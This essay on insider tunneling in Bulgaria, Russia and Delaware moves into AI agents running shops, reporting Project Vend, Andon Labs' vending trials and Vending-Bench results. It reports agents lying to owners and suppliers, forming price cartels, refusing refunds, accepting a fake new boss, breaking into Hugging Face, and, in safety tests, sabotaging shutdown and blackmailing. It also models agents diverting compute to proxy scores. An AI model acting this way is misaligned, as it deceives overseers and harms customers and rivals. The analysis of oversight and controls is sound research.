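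The 2002 law required companies to give every shareholder tradable rights to buy new shares. At Sofarma, the rights attached to one old share would have been worth about 10 leva, enough to make up for the fall in its price. The law also required an owner who reached 50, 67 or 90 percent of the shares to offer to buy the rest. The securities regulator and a majority of the minority shareholders had to approve the price, and only an owner with at least 90 percent could delist the company.

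To check whether the new law explained why minority shareholders began to take part equally in share issues, Atanasov and colleagues looked at 79 companies that issued shares after delisting and so were not covered by it. Minority shareholders in those companies fared no better after 2002. At listed companies, buyout offers after the reform averaged 74 percent above the recent share price, but there were only 21 such offers, and only ten from before the reform to compare them with.

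Share prices also responded. The researchers used each company's ownership and finances to estimate how likely it had been to dilute or delist. In the first quarter of 2002, when the regulator began enforcing the new rules, the ratio of market value to book value rose by 40 to 80 percent at high-risk companies relative to low-risk ones, depending on the measure of risk.

But reported profits fell at the high-risk companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in risk was associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points in return on assets, which averaged only 4 percent. Atanasov and colleagues think insiders who could no longer take shares cheaply took more of the profits instead. Other causes are possible, but they would also have to account for the rise in those companies' share prices.

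An example from the study shows how both could happen. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if its insider were honest. Under the old law, there is a three-in-four chance that he will dilute the other shareholders. If he does, there is a three-in-four chance that he will then buy them out cheaply. Each step costs them 60 percent of what they have left, so investors value the company at about 42. If the new law stops both practices and the insider takes a quarter of the profits instead, the value rises to 75.

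The new government also strengthened the regulator and cut the capital gains tax. Comparing companies controls for changes that affected them all equally, but it cannot separate the effect of the written rules from that of their enforcement. Trading was thin, and the median company had three trades a year. The reform came too late for shareholders in companies that had already delisted.

### Tax collectors as enforcers in Russia

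Russia strengthened a different obstacle to insider theft after Vladimir Putin's election in 2000 by enforcing corporate taxes more strictly. *Theft and Taxes* (Desai, Dyck and Zingales, 2004) shows how stricter enforcement can make shareholders richer even though companies pay more tax.

The model of the first section can include a tax at rate t on reported profits. If diverted money escapes the tax, the insider takes

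s = [1 − α(1 − t)]/k.

Suppose the controlling insider owns half the firm, the tax rate is 20 percent, and the firm earns 100 before he takes anything. If k is 1, he takes 60. The firm reports the other 40 and pays 8 in tax, which leaves 32 for shareholders. If better enforcement raises k to 2, he takes 30, and the firm pays 14 in tax and has 56 left for shareholders. A higher tax rate leads him to take more, because each dollar left in the firm is worth less to him.

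Desai and colleagues found that share prices rose at the Russian companies the tax authorities targeted, while the premium for voting shares fell. Rising oil prices might explain the higher share prices, but they would not obviously make votes less valuable. The Moscow exchange was so illiquid that the researchers had few prices to work with. *Tax Enforcement and Income Diversion* (2019) avoids this problem by directly estimating how much income a large sample of Russian firms diverted between 1999 and 2004. Insiders took less after enforcement tightened, both at firms accused of tax evasion and at the largest firms in the sample, where the threat of enforcement may have been enough.

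These results qualify Djankov and colleagues' finding that public penalties did not help. Their study covered the penalties written into law, whereas Russian insiders faced officials who had begun to use their powers. But officials could also use those powers against shareholders, as they did only a few years later with the tax claims that broke up Yukos.

### Delaware's new safe harbors

Delaware recently made controlling shareholders' deals harder to challenge. Under the older rule that Djankov and colleagues describe, a board accused of self-dealing had to prove that both the process and the price were fair, a standard called entire fairness. If disinterested directors or shareholders had approved the deal, the plaintiff had to prove it was unfair, but the court still reviewed its fairness. According to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section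 144* (2026), later decisions, including one about Match Group, expanded this review and worried companies.

In March 2025, Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which created "safe harbors" for deals involving a controlling shareholder. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to seek approval from an informed committee of disinterested directors, disinterested minority shareholders, or both. If a deal meets the requirements, the safe harbors protect the controlling shareholder and the directors from damages and other court remedies.

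A shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy challenged Delaware's SB 21 in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that the law unlawfully limited the court's powers and wiped out existing claims. The law covers past deals as well as new ones, except those already in court by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the challenge on 27 February 2026 (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*).

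Suppose a company pays its controlling shareholder $100 million for assets worth $80 million. Under the old rule, a judge could examine the price even if a committee had approved it. The new rule makes the outside owners depend much more on whether the committee was informed and disinterested. Directors who are called independent may not be disinterested. At Parmalat, the supposedly independent director was an old friend of the founder.

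A system that relies on approval can protect shareholders. British judges rarely assess whether self-dealing transactions are fair, yet Britain ranked third on the anti-self-dealing index because disinterested shareholders had to approve them after receiving independent advice. Italy, where disinterested directors could approve the deal and shareholders then had little chance of overturning it, ranked 35th. Whether Delaware ends up closer to Britain or Italy will depend partly on how often companies let minority shareholders vote and how strictly judges decide who counts as disinterested.

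## What AI agents did when given a business to run

AI agents have run several small businesses, and their developers have published what happened to the money. The agents chose suppliers, set prices and decided what to buy. They lost money through their own mistakes and customers' tricks, and some recent agents cheated suppliers and customers to make the owner richer. The developers reported no tunneling, which would mean an agent diverting the owner's money to itself or to someone it favoured.

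### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

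The shop lost money. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. After one customer pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if 99 percent of customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius announced that it would stop giving discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

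For a time, Claudius mistakenly told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A human manager who did this would probably be stealing, but Claudius had no account of its own and nothing to gain. An owner who saw only the missing revenue could not have told whether the cause was error or theft.

Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. It also suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it grant requests too readily.

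Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase, in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had access to the purchase price of each item and instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

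Customers could also persuade Claudius to recognize a new boss. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that everyone in his part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius believed him and, after more confusion, announced that a staff member, Mihir, had become the actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to take back control. Installing him took only an unsupported claim in a chat, whereas Russian raiders needed forged documents to install a new director.

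Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick a similar pair of agents. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters got it to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The gains went to the customers, so an owner can lose nearly everything even if the agent takes nothing for itself.

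### Seven more vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. They had total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered a thousand of these, which came to $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counted this as a loss of $49,000. Most of this loss was apparently never realized, because the agent asked for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion. But its message to Andon Labs listed the $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

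Another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, falsely told one of Andon Labs' founders that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. It described in detail how the script worked, and did not admit to making up the script even when he threatened to shut the agent down.

Like the false accounts at Satyam, this misinformed the people in charge about the business, but the agent gained nothing from it. Andon Labs says practically all the deception it found consisted of inventing things to please a customer, but an owner who relied on the agent's reports would still be misled.

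### Vending-Bench

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. Another AI model wrote wholesalers' replies to the agent's emails, and a formula determined how much customers bought.

Each model ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But error caused losses in its worst and shortest runs. In the worst, it sold nothing and finished with $476. In the shortest, it tried to stock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

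In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, and customers demand refunds. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) compares recent models. Its balances are averages of six runs in which each agent worked alone, but some of the conduct it describes comes from separate games in which several agents competed at the same location.

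| Model | Average balance | Conduct towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

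Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

If the agent bought 1,000 sodas at the lower price, the owner would save $350 at the new supplier's expense. These agents deceived outsiders to enrich the owner, whereas the insiders in the earlier tunneling cases deceived or overpowered the owners to enrich themselves.

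The agents also treated rivals and customers badly. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 once noted that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Claude model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. That model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate his prices.

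Such conduct could still cost a real owner money if customers sued or stopped buying, or if regulators imposed fines. A score based on one year's closing balance excludes any later costs.

GPT-6 Astra made the most money and did not lie, so a high score did not require cheating. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 engaged in less misconduct than earlier Claude models and also earned less.

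The results also depend on the test. TechFeed reports that five days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. An agent might behave worse in a simulation because it recognizes that the business isn't real. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell video games from real life.

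### Shops with a lease and staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the shop, which had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock and hired two people. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and humans signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay.

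The reported problems were mostly errors. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (Resident, 2026) adds that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop does not sell. In August, Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

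In September, Slashdot carried a headline describing a shop with no customers that was "losing money fast". Luna, the agent running the shop, was not responsible for all of the losses. The founders had chosen the premises, where five months' rent comes to $37,500, and they did not expect the shop to make much money. They said they wanted to learn how much autonomy an agent could responsibly have.

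PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also had an agent named Mona run a café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks companies, reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and says Mona lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. These figures do not include the café's overall profit, so they do not show whether the owner gained.

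### Did any agent take from its owner?

The published accounts suggest this division of the causes. No trial reported diversion from the owner, so the table leaves out that column.

| Trial | Agent's errors | Tricks by outsiders | Deception for the owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Sales below cost, wrong payment account | Discounts, free goods | None reported |
| Wall Street Journal machine | Hard to separate from the tricks | All the stock given away | None reported |
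| Andon Labs' seven machines | Poor planning | Credit sold for a fiftieth of its value | Inventions, but mostly to please customers |
| Vending-Bench | Goods misordered or never stocked | None reported | None reported |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Too much paid for stock | Dishonest suppliers | False quotes, cartels, refused refunds |
| Andon Market | Too much stock, staffing mistakes | None reported | None clearly reported |

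The agents in these accounts did not divert money, but that is only weak evidence that agents would not do so if they could. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could not make payments and had to ask a human to complete each purchase. None of the accounts describes an agent with its own bank account or company, and every tunneling scheme in the earlier cases needed one of these in some form.

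A test could also miss a diversion. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer simulations of online stores, a supermarket and other shops, and notes that they score an agent mainly on its accumulated financial result. If an agent secretly overpaid a favoured supplier by $200, its final balance would be the same as if it had lost $200 by mistake. Researchers would have to read its messages and reasoning to tell which had happened. Andon Labs does this, but its automated monitors cover only short stretches of conversation and often cannot check whether a statement is true, so it also reviews longer records afterwards.

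Agents have also acted without authorization outside these business trials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scoring worked. This was not tunneling either, because the agents did not enrich themselves.

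The business trials were short and involved little money, and only the simulations lasted a full year. The owners watched closely and stepped in when something went wrong. Customers in AI companies' offices tried to fool the agents almost every day, which probably made manipulation look more common than it would be in an ordinary shop. The models also changed quickly. Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, and Luna started on Sonnet 4.6, all older than the models that lied to suppliers in September 2026.

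## How far the precedent applies to owners of firms run by AI agents

An AI agent that runs a firm owns none of it, so its cash-flow rights, α, are zero. It may also write the accounts its owners use to judge it, and it can move money faster than a court can stop it. Human insiders with similar advantages took nearly everything in some of the earlier cases. The agents in the business trials took nothing for themselves, but they had no bank accounts or companies through which to take anything. It is also unclear whether an agent has any use for what it could take, a question that did not arise with human insiders.

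### An insider with no shares

An agent that owns no shares has an α of zero, so the formula for the diversion rate becomes s = 1/k. The agent takes everything when k, the strength of the obstacles, is 1 or less, and at least nine-tenths when k is no more than about 1.11. Owning no shares does not make it much more dangerous than a salaried manager with a small stake. When k is 5, the agent takes 20 percent, and an insider who owns a tenth of the firm takes 18 percent.

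But the formula assumes that a diverted dollar is worth a full dollar to whoever takes it. A program may have no use for money, and its training may lead it to pursue the owner's profits even though it gets no dividends. To allow for both, let v be what a diverted dollar is worth to the agent, and w what a dollar of the owner's profit is worth to it. An agent values something, in this sense, if it reliably chooses actions that bring about more of it. It then diverts

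s = (v − w)/k,

or nothing if v is no greater than w. For a human insider, v is 1 and w is α.

| Value of a diverted dollar (v) | Value of a dollar of the owner's profit (w) | Obstacles (k) | Agent diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% |

The agent in the top row takes nothing no matter how weak the obstacles are, though it may still run the firm badly. In the last two rows, training has the same effect as giving a human insider 90 percent of the shares, which does not protect the owner if the obstacles are weak enough.

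### Would an agent have any use for money?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an AI agent with any long-term goal would want money, energy and especially computing power. It needs all three to pursue the goal, and it cannot run at all without computing power. But an agent whose goal ends when it has restocked a shelf has no reason to save resources.

Some experiments suggest that agents will act to keep themselves running. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites tests in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These were safety tests of 2025 models, and avoiding a shutdown is very different from taking almost everything a firm owns.

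Owners cannot look up v and w. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an agent's rewards to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. Even the designers therefore cannot be sure what the agent is optimizing. Training can also have effects far from its purpose. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. An agent that does well in a bookkeeping test might therefore behave differently when it negotiates a loan.

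The formula may not describe such an agent. Hadfield and Koh report that in some experiments language models choose as consistently as textbook economic decision-makers, but that other researchers dispute whether the models' preferences are stable. If those preferences are unstable, v and w have no fixed values, and the owner's losses would look more like the erratic mistakes in the vending trials than like planned theft.

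### Obstacles that human insiders did not face

The human insiders could own what they took, but an agent has no legal title to anything. Any money it diverts has to go to a person or a person's company, and a court can pursue either. Computing capacity is an exception, because the firm has already put it under the agent's control and the agent can use it for another purpose without owning it. The lack of legal title might also matter less if an agent could leave the firm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

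Owners can also see more of what an agent does. Investigators in Russia had to estimate the theft at Yukos from its revenue per barrel, while software can record every message an agent sends, every payment it makes, and often its written reasoning. The record helps only if the agent cannot alter it and somebody reads it. A firm that uses agents to save people's time may not want to spend that time reading logs.

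The owner of an AI-run firm also chooses the agent, can test it beforehand and can replace it, whereas Russia's bankers allegedly bought their positions with money taken from the state.

The power to replace an agent has a drawback, because an insider who expects to lose control soon has less reason to preserve the firm. Owners may replace an agent whenever a better model comes out. An agent whose goals outlast its job would then have a very short time horizon, unless it expected its successor to share those goals.

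Competition may also select the wrong agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster, and buyers cannot always tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This would be a total loss without theft, but the result depends on buyers never learning to recognize the mutants, and the model covers a whole economy rather than one firm.

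### Punishing a program

Prison cannot deter an AI agent as it deters a person. A fine or a shutdown could deter an agent with long-term goals, but only if the penalty falls on the right agent. Arbel and his co-authors point out that agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. If a group of agents moves a firm's money and then shuts down, there may be no agent left to punish.

A bad reputation would hurt the developer more than the agent. If a model stole from one client, its developer could lose thousands of others, so the developer has good reason to prevent theft. But that incentive restrains the agent only as far as the developer's training and controls work.

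Courts may also be too slow. Blycha and colleagues say that the legal system resolves questions about agents' conduct slowly and after the fact, if at all. Technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that someone authorized it, but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose their own system, in which a registry links every agent to an identified person or company and the agent's authority can be revoked.

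Until the law settles who is responsible, owners may pay for harm that their agents do to others. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. A firm whose agent defrauds suppliers could therefore owe those suppliers damages. If the claims were large enough, shareholders would be left with nothing even though the agent took nothing from them.

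Arbel and his co-authors propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, to make AI agents easier to punish. Humans would own the A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers on to other agents. No action would count as the company's without the certificate. Since the A-corp would hold the resources its agents need, the agents would have reason to avoid damages. A-corps with careless managers would lose their assets to agents with other goals and go out of business.

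This would help people whom the company harms, but it might not protect the company's owners. By the proposal's reasoning, an A-corp's goals would come to match those of its top AI managers. Yukos also pursued its managers' goals effectively in 1999, at the expense of its subsidiaries' other shareholders. An A-corp run by an agent that did not value dividends might obey the law, keep its assets safe and pay its owners as little as it could. The certificate would still help owners by making it easier to establish which company had moved their money.

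### When many firms use the same agent

Suppose an investor owns equal stakes in 100 firms, and each firm has a 1 percent chance every year of its agent taking everything it owns. If the risks are independent, he loses about one firm a year. If all 100 agents are copies of the same model and the danger is a single flaw in it, he has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but spreading his money across firms no longer protects him.

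Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which agents at many firms can cause a shared loss. Nobody receives what the agents divert. Each firm gives its agent an amount A of computing capacity, and the agent diverts b of it to a proxy task, such as passing software tests without writing software that does what the firm needs. It chooses b to maximize

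m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

The first term is the profit the firm can expect to keep. The second is the agent's score on the proxy task, where ψ is the weight of the score and b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops raising the score. The fraction m is below 1 because the agents' combined diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. Pinter gives the 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents harming other firms.

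Changes in market prices discourage the agents from diverting more computing capacity. When they divert more, firms have less useful capacity and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. But more diversion also makes the disaster more likely, which lowers m and makes useful work less attractive relative to the proxy task, whose score the disaster does not affect.

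If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at different levels of diversion. Pinter's illustration has three possible outcomes. The last three columns of this table follow from his equations, and output is shown as a percentage of what the firms would produce with no diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any disaster | Chance of disaster | Output people can expect to keep |
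|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 92% | 83% | 17% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 1.5% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in what agents expect would move the economy away from it. The bottom row shows a near-total loss. Diverting 87 percent of the capacity reduces output by only a third, and the rest of the loss comes from the disaster, which Pinter assumes for this illustration destroys 99 percent of output. An owner whose own agent worked perfectly would lose almost as much as the others. Looters' loans in Dallas similarly ruined honest developers.

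Small differences between agents can also have large effects. Pinter sets ψ at 0.023 in the illustration, but above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains. If ψ is low enough, agents divert nothing, so an agent can have a partly wrong goal without acting on it.

In Pinter's main model, an agent never diverts everything, because he assumes that the last bit of useful capacity is extremely valuable. When he assumes constant returns instead, each agent aims to divert a fixed amount, regardless of capacity. If that amount is 10 units, a firm with 100 units loses a tenth of its capacity and a firm with 8 units loses all of it. In the basic tunneling model, by contrast, large and small firms lose the same fraction.

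To find more realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates, three times each. The resulting figures are guesses by the same kind of system whose conduct is in question. The models' central estimates imply that agents divert 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity and that the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Pinter notes that the low diversion is largely an assumption the models supplied rather than a result. In two of the 36 scenarios they suggested, the chance of a disaster was about 68 and 83 percent.

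### Does a smarter agent cost its owner more?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson questions the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that "an automated corporation may just take the money and run". According to Hanson, economists have found over decades of research that people tend to lose more by relying on agents when the agents' actions and information are hidden, when results depend heavily on luck, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause larger losses, other things equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are still modest.

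Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune. He thinks the child would probably do better with more capable managers, and that anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to show why. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also considers the economic theory and common law of agency a robust framework for dealing with AI agents.

The cases partly support Hanson. The insiders who took nearly everything had control and faced weak obstacles, so they did not need to be exceptionally clever. In Project Vend, better models and tools reduced the owner's losses. Competition between AI developers should also make agents easier to replace than a founder with 51 percent of the votes.

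But other items on Hanson's list are reasons to worry more about AI agents than about human managers. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than human managers, and they can take far more actions than an owner can watch. Greater ability also matters if it lowers k, for instance by letting an agent produce false accounts that an auditor cannot detect.

The theory is also little help with the most extreme cases, because most of its models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the owner knows every action open to the agent. Few include an agent who understands the business better than an owner who makes mistakes. A model that leaves out ruinous actions cannot be used to estimate how likely they are. Where contracts could not be enforced, as in Russia, ordinary managers caused near-total losses. The rich child would likewise be much safer in a country with honest courts, whoever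 managed the fortune. However, owners have never known every action open to their managers, and most have not lost everything.

### People who tunnel with agents

The precedent applies most closely when a person controls the agents and uses them to rob the other owners. That person has a use for money and can own companies and foreign bank accounts. The agents make the theft cheaper. If a founder owns 30 percent of a firm and k, the cost of stealing, is 2, he takes 35 percent of the firm's value. If agents halve the cost of setting up shell companies and falsifying records, k falls to 1 and he takes 70 percent, and once k falls to 0.7 he takes everything.

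A founder who replaced his finance department with AI agents would also need fewer human accomplices to loot the firm. The Czech fund managers needed the help of factory managers, and the fraud at Parmalat needed a willing finance staff. Any employee can refuse or go to the police. The agents might refuse too, and prosecutors could later use their logs to convict him.

Counting on an agent to refuse would be risky. Several agents in the vending simulations lied to suppliers because it made money for the business. An agent that takes instructions from the founder might also lie to the other shareholders, unless its training or instructions make clear that they are owners too.

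The company that supplies the agents could also become an insider. It owns no shares in its clients' firms, and it can keep whatever it takes. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents that shop on people's behalf might favour certain marketplaces, or that a third party might manipulate their choices. Suppose a supplier's agents buy $10 million of computing services a year for each of 1,000 firms, and steer the orders to the supplier's affiliate at 5 percent above the market price. Each firm loses about $500,000 a year, perhaps too little to notice, and the supplier gains about $500 million. Fear of losing clients would probably keep the supplier from taking much more from any one firm.

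### What owners can copy from the cases

The easiest precaution is to check the cash independently, which at Parmalat required asking the bank one question. The owner of an AI-run firm should get balances from the bank through a channel that the agent cannot alter, and ask lenders how much the firm owes, because accounts can omit debts, as Adelphia's did. Checking balances would expose invented cash but not inflated prices, since the bank's figures would be correct even if the firm had overpaid a supplier.

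Any deal in which the agent, its supplier or the person instructing it has an interest should therefore need approval from someone with nothing to gain from it. Britain protects shareholders largely in this way. The approver should not be another copy of the same model, which may have the same weaknesses, as the AI chief executive in Project Vend did. A limit on single payments is not enough, because an agent that needs approval above $1,000 can make a hundred payments of $900 without it. There should also be a limit on the total paid to each supplier and its affiliates.

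Owners also need a secure record of who owns the firm and who may give the agent orders. Without one, an outsider could do what the Russian raiders did just by convincing the agent that he is its new boss. The agent should not be able to edit the share register or issue new shares. A digital certificate like the one Arbel and his co-authors propose could show the agent which instructions are genuine, as long as the owner can cancel the certificate.

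Finally, owners can grant powers in stages, which few of the outside owners in the earlier cases could do. An agent might first recommend purchases, then place orders that a person pays for, and later spend from a separate account with a small balance. Such checks cost money, but in Pinter's one-sector model people are better off if all firms shift a little of their spending from computing capacity to verification. A good record with small sums is limited evidence of how an agent will handle large ones, because an insider may behave well as long as he expects to gain more by waiting. Even an agent with years of good results should not be able to move more money between checks than its owner can afford to lose.
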